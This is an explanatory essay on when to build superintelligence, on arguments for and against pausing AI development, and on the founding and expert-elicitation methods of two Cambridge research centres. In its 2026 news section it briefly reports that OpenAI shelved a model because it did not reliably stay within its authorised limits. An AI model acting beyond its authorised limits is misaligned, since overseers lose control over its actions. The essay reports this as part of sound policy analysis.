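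Future people seem to have the most to lose from delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are burning through energy that a more advanced civilisation could use. On his most cautious estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. This seems to be a reason to progress as fast as possible.

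Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a one-point rise in the chance of losing it all.

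Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age while waiting for the technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) analyses this trade-off in detail and deliberately leaves future generations aside. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

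His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching now beats never launching when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

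The real choice is more likely to be about when to launch, since safety research can lower the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's model, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

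Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, which makes r about 0.105. The formula gives 18.6%, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the wait at 8.1 months. For every million people, the first month of safety work saves about 1,750 lives in expectation. About 2,080 of the million die of other causes during that month, and about 1,660 of them would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting the first month therefore saves more lives than it loses, but each further month of safety work removes slightly less risk, and after about eight months the losses are larger.

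The table shows how the answer changes with the speed of safety work.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Launch when the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work is very slow, the best choice in the model is to launch at a 69% risk of killing everyone, because people would gain little by waiting.

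These results depend heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would make lives extremely long. If it added only 20 years, the wait given by the same formula would rise from eight months to nearly 11 years. The wait also depends on how long a person already expects to live. Under the original assumptions, someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait about four years, while someone who expects ten should want to launch immediately. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from haste, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster.

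Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity as a whole. The danger of waiting is that some other disaster wipes out humanity first. In this model, people should launch once the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success is no higher than the yearly risk of such a disaster. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the figure Stern used for discounting, and everything else in the example stays the same, they should wait 29 years, until the risk of launching is down to 0.9%. At Bostrom's death rate, just over half the people now alive would have died by then.

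With the same facts, then, the best launch date is eight months away for present people and nearly three decades away for humanity. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. With a background risk of 0.5% a year, the threshold in the example rises to 4.5%. Binder also found that selfish actors should accept larger risks than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. A new technique could make launching safe enough to tempt a selfish company long before it was safe enough for everyone else.

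### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's paper. At 58, he has more to gain from faster AI development than the average person in Bostrom's model. But he cares about future generations, and he thinks most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks a decision this large needs the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A vote would protect people now alive from a gamble they don't want, though it couldn't include anyone born later.

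Readers on the forum LessWrong raised similar objections to *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, who had written about gradual disempowerment, thought the model left out much of what existing people value, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the present-people view all things considered, but that it might deserve some weight in a "moral parliament" of several views. He added that governments spend far less on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste than on the comfort of living citizens. Another reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, so the model describes present people's interests more narrowly than most of them would.

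The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome, although several readers feared that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in servitude. Because the model uses averages, it gives a 97% chance that everybody dies the same value as a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years, even though hardly anyone would choose the second for other people.

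Bostrom says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. His tentative advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. In his models, the best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years. He also imagines safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such a test would usually catch a system with a 95% risk, but a system with a 20% risk would pass four times out of five and one with a 10% risk nine times out of ten, so a few tests could hardly distinguish the two lower risks.

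Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including work moving to "less scrupulous actors", an exemption for the military, and a temporary ban becoming permanent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a company's existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. A month's pause makes sense only if it reduces later danger by more than the danger added during that month.

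### Survival, open options and a good future

Toby Ord has proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long period, which he calls the long reflection, deciding what to do with its future. On this view, the present generation's main task is to keep options open. It has to prevent extinction, and also any regime or technology that would settle humanity's future before people have thought about it properly.

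William MacAskill argues in his *Better Futures* essays (2025) that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what it might have done. A rich and peaceful society could make one terrible moral mistake, as slave-owning societies did. For example, if it created vast numbers of digital minds that could suffer and treated them as property, most of the value of that future might be lost.

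MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how good things will be if people survive. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving world would, on average, be 10% as good as the best achievable one. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best possible value. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

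The 10% figure for the quality of the future is a guess, and nobody has an agreed scale for measuring it. The multiplication also doesn't show which problem people should work on, because raising the chance of survival by a tenth, from 80% to 88%, is worth the same as raising the quality of the future by a tenth, from 10% to 11%. MacAskill argues that quality has much more room for improvement. But philosophers still disagree about what a good future is, while engineers know roughly what a safer AI system would look like.

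People have to decide who will control a superintelligent AI system before it exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that people should work only on alignment, which means making an AI system share its makers' aims. On this view, if superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, all other preparations will have been wasted, and if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems. But an aligned system still serves somebody's aims. If it serves a dictator, it will solve the dictator's problems, and people may have no way to change that afterwards.

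A deeper objection is that people in the 2020s have no right to choose the aims of people in the 2220s. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. He thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. This objection is strong against building a favourite ideal into machines that nobody can change, but much weaker against MacAskill's more practical proposals, such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, because those proposals leave later people freer.

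A generation that can't foresee which of its convictions will look like mistakes has good reason to prefer arrangements its successors can undo. They could repeal a bad law on AI, but they couldn't reverse extinction and could probably do very little about a permanent AI-run regime. By the same reasoning, a pause in AI development should include a way to end it. Keeping options open is still not a neutral aim, since few people would want to undo a permanent ban on slavery.

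### The problem of many hands

No one person decides how fast AI develops. A powerful model depends on investors, chip designers, engineers, executives, customers and regulators, and each can say the others are responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When enough people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

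Good records can solve the practical difficulty of finding out who did what. The moral difficulty is that each person may truthfully say that their own contribution made no difference. Parfit answered this in *Reasons and Persons* with the case of a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts very wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer who brings a dangerous system forward by an afternoon can't be excused because the change is so small.

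Shared responsibility need not be equal. An engineer can refuse a task or report a danger, a chief executive can change the schedule, and a government can bind every company in its territory. What each ought to do depends on what they can affect, what they know and what they would have to sacrifice.

Institutions normally divide this work. Price and Connelly cite cockpit checklists and emergency-room triage, which set out in advance who must do what. No such procedures exist for new dangers. Price and Connelly argued against *Nature* that when an institution is missing, its responsibility passes, "for the time being", to other institutions that can influence the outcome.

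They suggest that those others listen to the experts, as far as it's possible to tell who the experts are, and not hold unwelcome news against them. They also suggest expecting attacks on the experts' character from people whose interests the experts threaten, and ignoring these attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. A hospital manager shouldn't be able to overrule a consultant about critical care, however annoying the consultant is.

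Spreading responsibility so widely risks bringing back the problem of many hands, since each journal, university and company can easily leave the duty to the others. If the duty is this broad only "for the time being", because the right institution doesn't exist, the most useful thing its temporary bearers can do may be to help create that institution.

### "If we stop, someone less careful will build it"

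AI companies that admit the danger often defend their work by saying that others would do it worse. The argument needs five premises:

1. If we stop, someone else will build the same thing almost as soon.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. By staying at the front, we can make the outcome safer.
4. Our presence doesn't make rivals hurry enough to cancel that benefit.
5. It is right to take part in something dangerous if doing so reduces the danger.

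In an invented case, two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful one would run a 5% risk of catastrophe and the careless one 15%, so the overall risk is 10%. If the careful company leaves, the risk rises to 15%, so on these numbers it should stay. But competition also makes companies cut corners. If the race raises each company's risk by half, to 7.5% and 22.5%, the overall risk is 15%, the same as if the careful company had left. If the effect is any stronger, the careful company does harm by staying.

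The calculation also changes if the careful company's departure slows the whole field. Suppose the delay is two years, and safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. The careless company's risk then falls from 15% to about 12%, and a race that raises each company's risk by just over a fifth is enough to defeat the argument for staying. Outsiders can't easily measure these effects, and the people best placed to estimate them work for companies that profit from staying.

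The argument can also fail in simpler ways. Companies can't all be more careful than their rivals, so most of the companies that use it must be wrong about themselves. The argument also leaves out choices other than staying or leaving. A company that is six months ahead can pause for five without letting anyone overtake it. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he thinks any current lead is a few months at most. A company without a lead can offer to stop if its rivals do.

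Even if every factual premise is true, some people will deny that reducing a danger justifies taking part in it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. Williams thought it was a mistake to treat George's convictions as one more item in the calculation. George might be right to refuse. That is less clear if his presence would prevent a massacre, and the extinction of humanity would be far worse than a massacre.

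Individual employees are in a similar position, since a company can replace an engineer who resigns. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge in which researchers would stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but only if enough of their peers across all the leading companies promised the same. Nobody would have to stop alone, and companies would find it much harder to replace everyone at once. The idea draws partly on the example of biologists who voluntarily halted their work towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

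Countries could make a similar bargain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. If such an agreement were effective, it would no longer be true that someone else will build the system anyway. But an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

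### What people did in 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy applies the replacement argument. A careful company might do the same in the two-company example, but if the leading companies stay level and all adopt this rule, none of them will ever pause.

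By September, some executives and researchers at AI companies thought they couldn't safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose limits on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

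The newsletter The Attack Surface reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open statement, apparently the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It is harder for any company to dismiss so many people as a disgruntled few. But signing the statement does not commit anyone to stop work, whereas the conditional pledge would.

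The companies did pause some work. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI followed its two-week training pause in August with another pause in September, the Associated Press reported. According to Reuters, it also shelved a model planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. These decisions show that a leading company can pause work for weeks when it has a strong enough reason. But they came after the companies' own systems had misbehaved, so they are weak evidence that a company would do the same for the sake of people born in 2200.

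President Trump resisted slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, November 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine powerful models before release. Voters seem to want more than this. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

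Researchers are divided. In early October, Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development. If this is the same survey, the higher figure presumably includes people who wanted to stop altogether.

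A sample of about a hundred can't represent the whole field. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on a survey of more than 4,000 researchers and suggests that the existential threat isn't the main concern for most of them. But the researchers were asked what worried them most, and someone can worry more about misinformation while still thinking extinction likely enough to justify a pause.

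Very little of this depends on future people. When Coxon left Anthropic, he warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted by Common Dreams, which is a threat to the living. Trump's argument about China concerns national advantage, and none of Amodei's three steps requires anyone to consider later generations. A survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet is an exception. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the survey's definition of humanity's downfall included a permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, which could happen without any deaths. Estimates of the risk ranged from low to between 60% and 80%, and some respondents thought nobody knew enough to give a figure.

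Appeals to the interests of people alive today are enough to justify pauses of weeks or months, and on high estimates of the risk they can justify years. They give weaker support to an open-ended halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose. In Bostrom's model, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, people alive today should stop waiting once the risk falls to 19%. Anyone who wants them to wait until it falls to 1% has to persuade them to consider more than their own safety.

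## Why did Cambridge found two centres, and why in a university?

By 2026 presidents and chief executives were arguing in public about how fast to develop AI. Fifteen years earlier, the subject was so marginal that Huw Price, who knew about Good's intelligence explosion, had never met anyone who treated it as urgent. That changed in the Copenhagen taxi when, as Price tells it, he asked Jaan Tallinn what he was working on. Tallinn's comparison of AI with heart disease and cancer intrigued him. He was also impressed that a man who had helped build Skype now spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds.

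### Three founders

Price was moving to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, where he already knew Martin Rees, the Master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. In 2003 Rees had published *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States). According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us*, his message was that this is the first of the Earth's 45 million centuries in which one species holds the planet's future in its hands. Whitehead reports in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* that Rees put the chance of civilisation ending this century as high as 50:50.

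Rees worried most about biotechnology. Building a nuclear bomb has so far taken a state, but Price told Sergay that as the tools of biotechnology get cheaper, a few people working alone may be able to design a new microbe, email the design to a laboratory and get a vial back.

The founders had different views of the odds. Price guessed that AI and synthetic biology each carried an existential risk of between zero and 10% this century, and he stressed that he was no expert. A Cambridge zoologist he met was most afraid of designer bacteria and found the danger from AI comparatively far-fetched. But the scholars Price talked to agreed that hardly anyone was studying these dangers properly. A research centre was a sensible response because they didn't yet know which danger was greatest. If they had known, they could have put their money straight into reducing it.

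Price saw himself as a "catalyst" between Tallinn and Rees, and took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. They began planning CSER in spring 2012, and the university announced the proposal that November. The centre had no premises, researchers or long-term funding, but Whitehead counted 26 scientists who had signed up to help, including the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the geneticist George Church.

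### Three years of fundraising

Price sought help from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom had run since 2005. In January 2013 Price, Rees, Dasgupta and Bostrom asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". While they waited, a gift from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops and the time to write more applications. It also paid for some of the time of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI manager who ran CSER in its first months. CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre, hosted CSER and handled practical matters.

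The bid got through the first two rounds and ranked highly, but the Council didn't select it in the last, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER funding update new sponsors*. The centre kept going for another year with money from two more donors: Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran a New York fund that invested in new companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later told Sergay that traditional funders don't easily support ideas that look so far ahead and cross so many disciplines. He may be right, but the failed bid is weak evidence of this. The European Research Council rejects most applications, and its assessors ranked this one highly, which they are unlikely to have done if they thought the subject silly.

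The first large grant came from a private foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* gives the sum as $2,744,668 for three years from October 2015, with Price as project director. The plan was to start with a rough model of what studying and managing such risks would need, try out parts of it, and learn from what went wrong. The grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers, who worked on subjects such as how to spot new risks early and how AI systems make decisions. Other funders then paid for specialists in synthetic biology, environmental tipping points and AI policy to join them.

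CSER's first researchers arrived in September 2015, nearly three years after the announcement. People outside the universities moved faster. Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute, an independent American organisation, in 2014, and by January 2015 it had a $10 million grants programme for AI safety, funded by Elon Musk. If speed had mattered most, the founders would have done better to avoid a university, for example by having Tallinn pay researchers directly.

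### A second centre for AI

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, was offering its first Research Centres up to £10 million each over ten years. According to *Pioneering intelligent futures* (Trinity College, Cambridge), the Trust wanted "bold, disruptive thinking" and chose four proposals, including one for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed that proposal at CSER, and the University of Cambridge (2015) announced the award that December. Price said it couldn't have happened without CRASSH, which helped bring together people from four universities and many disciplines.

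Price led CFI with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning. Bostrom led the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that about ten postdoctoral jobs would open across the partners. He thought the grant's length was one of its most important features, because talented people could now expect to make a lasting career in the subject.

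The size of the grants supports his view. Templeton's came to about $0.9 million a year and Leverhulme's to about $1.5 million, which is not vastly more. However, a researcher on a three-year project has to start looking for another job after about two years, while a ten-year grant is long enough for somebody to finish a doctorate, hold a first research post and begin to train others.

CFI opened in October 2016 with a different aim from CSER's. CSER's researchers try to prevent the worst outcomes from several sources, including engineered diseases, environmental collapse and AI. CFI's researchers work only on AI, and in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price describes their mission as making the best of AI's opportunities over the coming decades. Their first projects, listed by the University of Cambridge (2016), dealt with autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, transparent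 algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy.

Price explained to Sergay why he treated AI this way by imagining a graph of possible outcomes. For synthetic biology, most of the outcomes lie in the middle and are fairly good, such as new antibiotics, with a thin tail of disasters. For AI he expected a U shape, with utopia at one end, dystopia at the other and not much in between. If he is right, steering away from dystopia also means steering towards utopia, and somebody has to work out what that would be like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would put most of the probability in the middle. On their view, CFI's work on algorithms and democracy matters more than anything its researchers might do about superintelligence.

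In practice the two missions overlapped. CSER's stated aims include gaining the benefits of technology, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that long-term safety would be at CFI's core. The wider mission still had an advantage, because people could join without believing that AI threatened humanity. Margaret Boden, a pioneer of cognitive science, thought AGI unlikely in this century or the next, yet Price counted her as a great supporter of both centres.

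The difference also affects what each centre can do for future generations. CSER succeeds if later generations exist and still have a future worth having. CFI's researchers can also ask what kind of institutions those generations will inherit, which is closer to MacAskill's concern with how good a surviving world would be. But "making the best of AI" is vague enough for the chief executive of any AI company to endorse, because it leaves open who should benefit and how much risk is acceptable in pursuing it.

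### The reputation trap

The founders chose a university mainly for its reputation. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls telling Rees in spring 2012 that some of the topics they wanted CSER to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered. Serious risks might be going unexamined because scientists didn't want to look foolish. The founders therefore planned to use Cambridge's reputation, and that of their supporters, to counter this reluctance. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Price likewise said that it was "an additional danger" if real risks stayed outside serious investigation for sociological reasons.

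He later developed this into a general account of how a subject becomes untouchable, using cold fusion as his example. In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a news conference that atomic nuclei seemed to be fusing inside palladium filled with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion normally needs enormous temperatures, so a reaction on a laboratory bench would have meant a new source of clean energy. Many groups tried to repeat the result and most failed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025) describes how the claims came to seem disreputable as well as false.

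Price thinks the second judgement did separate damage. He calls the result a "reputation trap", and it works roughly like this:

1. After the failures of 1989, most scientists conclude that cold fusion is pseudoscience.
2. Anyone who takes it seriously now risks their own reputation, so respected researchers stay away.
3. The people who continue to work on it report positive results, but they're already disreputable, so nobody checks.
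4. Since no respected scientist has confirmed the effect, everyone still regards it as pseudoscience.

The reasoning is circular. A failure to repeat an experiment is a provisional reason to doubt the result, and later successes should reduce that doubt, but inside the trap nobody looks at them. Price experienced a milder version of the trap. An editor proposed his essay on cold fusion for an annual collection of Australian science writing, and a physicist on the committee vetoed it.

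He doesn't think such traps are always bad. They protect ordinary research from distraction, and he accepts that far more fringe ideas have come to nothing than have proved right. Scientists usually work out which ideas are right eventually. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for claiming that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but they later won a Nobel Prize for it, and patients did get better treatment, though late. A warning about an existential risk is different because being proved right eventually is no use. A false alarm also does far less harm than a missed disaster, a point Price later pressed against *Nature*.

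Price and his colleagues built this argument into the Templeton project. One of its five parts covered risk and the culture of science. In 2017 CSER held a workshop on whether scientists could "engineer a Maverick Room", where people with unpopular warnings would get a fair hearing.

### When prestige misleads

Price's own use of the idea shows how hard it is to apply. In 2011 physicists on an experiment in Italy called OPERA seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. The same year Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, said he had a cold fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. Price and a physicist friend bet a dinner on which claim was less unlikely. The friend chose the neutrinos, because respectable scientists had done the work. Price chose the reactor, because it needed only an undiscovered route to energy that everyone agrees is stored in atomic nuclei,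 whereas the neutrinos would have overturned the theory of relativity.

The neutrino claim failed first, when it turned out that someone on the team hadn't tightened an optical lead properly. By late 2015 Price was hopeful that he would win his dinner. Two groups of physicists had tested Rossi's device and reported excess heat, a larger version was reportedly running in Florida, and Price suspected that the field would soon be mainstream. Then Rossi's backers refused to pay the $89 million that he said they owed him for a successful trial. He sued them and settled out of court in 2017. Price travelled to Stockholm that November to watch a demonstration and wasn't convinced.

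The friend was wrong about neutrinos because he or she trusted reputation, while Price was wrong about Rossi because he distrusted it. Neither was foolish, but they had no good substitute for checking the claims. The OPERA team found its mistake within months, whereas the dispute about Rossi's reactor ended in a private settlement instead of a public test.

Physics also gave reasons to doubt cold fusion. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a blogger's reply to Price, pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays it should give off. Price answered such objections by saying that the physicists he asked called cold fusion highly unlikely but couldn't call it impossible. Price and the blogger can both be right, since scientists may have good reasons to disbelieve a claim and still be wrong to punish a colleague who wants to test it.

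A university that sets out to take neglected ideas seriously will also endorse some bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 strange warnings are in circulation and one of them is correct. A very good research centre examines them all, endorses the correct one and wrongly endorses only 5% of the rest. That makes about 50 false warnings and one true one, so a warning endorsed by Cambridge would still have only about a one in 51 chance of being right. This may be fine if the endorsement means "worth another look", because it reduces 1,000 warnings to a manageable 51. It becomes a serious problem if ministers or journalists take the endorsement to mean that the warning is probably correct.

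The argument from the danger of ignoring a warning has another weakness, similar to that of calculations with tiny probabilities and enormous populations. Anyone can make their warning seem more dangerous to ignore by describing a worse disaster, even without evidence. Price's rule therefore needs a minimum level of plausibility, and people will disagree about where to set it for the same reasons that made the subject controversial.

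Prestige doesn't transfer well between subjects. In 2023 Price and Connelly told *Nature* to listen to the experts on AI, but CSER's most famous supporters in 2012 were known for work in other fields, Hawking and Rees for cosmology. Their fame could draw attention to the danger from AI, but it wasn't evidence about that danger. Even within a subject, an eminent scientist can be badly wrong. Ernest Rutherford, who ran Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory and was the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". According to Price, the physicist Leo Szilard read about this in the newspapers and worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

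The founders had an answer to much of this. They wanted CSER to find out which neglected risks needed attention and which people "could safely" leave "on the sidelines". Under that plan, Cambridge endorses investigating a risk without endorsing any particular conclusion about it. It's a good plan, but a centre for existential risk can raise money more easily by finding that a risk is serious than by finding that it's negligible, which gives its researchers an awkward incentive. A reasonable test is whether they can name alarming possibilities they have studied and set aside.

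### What else a university offered

Cambridge offered connections as well as reputation. Price described his job to Sergay as "academic engineering", by which he meant building the communities that others would need. He wanted horizontal connections between disciplines, so that a lawyer, a biologist and a decision theorist could work on the same problem, and vertical ones up to governments and down to technology companies. Cambridge already had most of the disciplines within walking distance, and its Centre for Science and Policy introduced academics to officials.

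He also thought others would benefit from having a "red team" at a place like Cambridge, a group whose task is to keep pointing out the worst case. Most people who study pandemics or AI have good reasons to concentrate on milder, more likely problems. If nobody has the job of thinking about extinction, everyone can end up neglecting it without ever deciding to.

Price even wanted to use stigma himself. He said that technologists want their peers' approval like anyone else, so a community that valued responsible work could make careless companies lose standing. The same social pressure keeps scientists away from cold fusion. Price objects to it only when it is used against people who ask questions, so his approach depends heavily on whether the community can tell an honest dissenter from a reckless one.

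Price also had a precedent in mind. He held a chair named after Bertrand Russell, and he noted in his newspaper essay that Russell spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war. According to the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*, Price admires this part of Russell's work most. In 1955 Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of the hydrogen bomb, and most of the scientists who signed it were Nobel laureates. The manifesto led two years later to a meeting in the Canadian village of Pugwash, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to avoid a nuclear war. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Like CSER, they began with eminent people who used their reputations to get others to listen to an unwelcome subject.

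Russell's career also shows that a university can fail its dissenters. Trinity, the college where Price took Tallinn to dinner, dismissed Russell from his lectureship in 1916 after a court convicted him over a leaflet defending a conscientious objector.

The scientists at Pugwash had two advantages that CSER's founders lacked. Everybody knew that nuclear weapons worked, and some of the scientists, including Szilard, had helped create them. In 2012 nobody had built the kind of AI that Tallinn feared. None of the three founders did AI research, so they would have to win over the people who did.

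## How do the Cambridge centres work on AI risk, and what has come of it?

Researchers usually study a danger by comparing past cases, but no existential catastrophe has ever happened. CSER's researchers have relied instead on systematic ways of consulting experts. In its case study for the 2021 research assessment, the University of Cambridge says the centre is particularly strong in "structured expert elicitation", a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements so as to limit bias.

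### Asking experts

In an ordinary meeting, people influence each other for bad reasons. If a famous professor opens by calling a danger negligible, junior colleagues may keep their doubts to themselves. A structured procedure makes everyone judge alone, both before and after they talk:

1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. An organiser shares all the estimates and reasons without names.
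3. The group discusses why the estimates differ.
4. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
5. The organiser combines the second estimates using a rule chosen in advance.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI-written software will shut down a country's power grid within ten years. Their first answers are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. In the discussion, they learn that the expert who said 40% was counting blackouts in a single city, and the one who said 1% didn't know how many grid controls are reachable over the internet. Their second answers are 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 15%. The average falls from 11.6% to 7%, while the median, or middle answer, stays at 5%.

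The discussion was useful because it exposed a misread question and a missing fact. But the experts' closer agreement doesn't show that they're right. If all five underestimate how fast AI is improving, discussion can bring their estimates together around the wrong number. The choice between the average and the median also matters, since the two still differ.

Horizon scanning uses similar steps to decide which new developments deserve attention. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan run largely from CSER. The 27 participants came from universities, industry, security and policy, and each proposed two to five developments that could greatly affect the world. The organisers used an example to show them how specific a proposal should be. Changes in the rules for experiments that make organisms more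 dangerous were about right, while research with both good and harmful uses was too broad and a single American symposium was too narrow.

After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 issues. The participants scored each one from 1 to 1,000 without knowing who had proposed it. They considered how plausible and how new the issue was, and how much it might affect society over the next 20 years or so. The organisers then converted each participant's scores to Z scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score is from that participant's average.

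Z scores keep people who use more of the scale from having more influence on the result. Suppose Ann gives three issues 500, 550 and 600, while Bob gives them 900, 500 and 100. They rank the issues in opposite orders, so neither ranking should prevail. But the raw averages are 700, 525 and 350, which follow Bob's order because he uses more of the scale. Ann's Z scores are −1, 0 and 1, and Bob's are 1, 0 and −1, so each issue averages zero.

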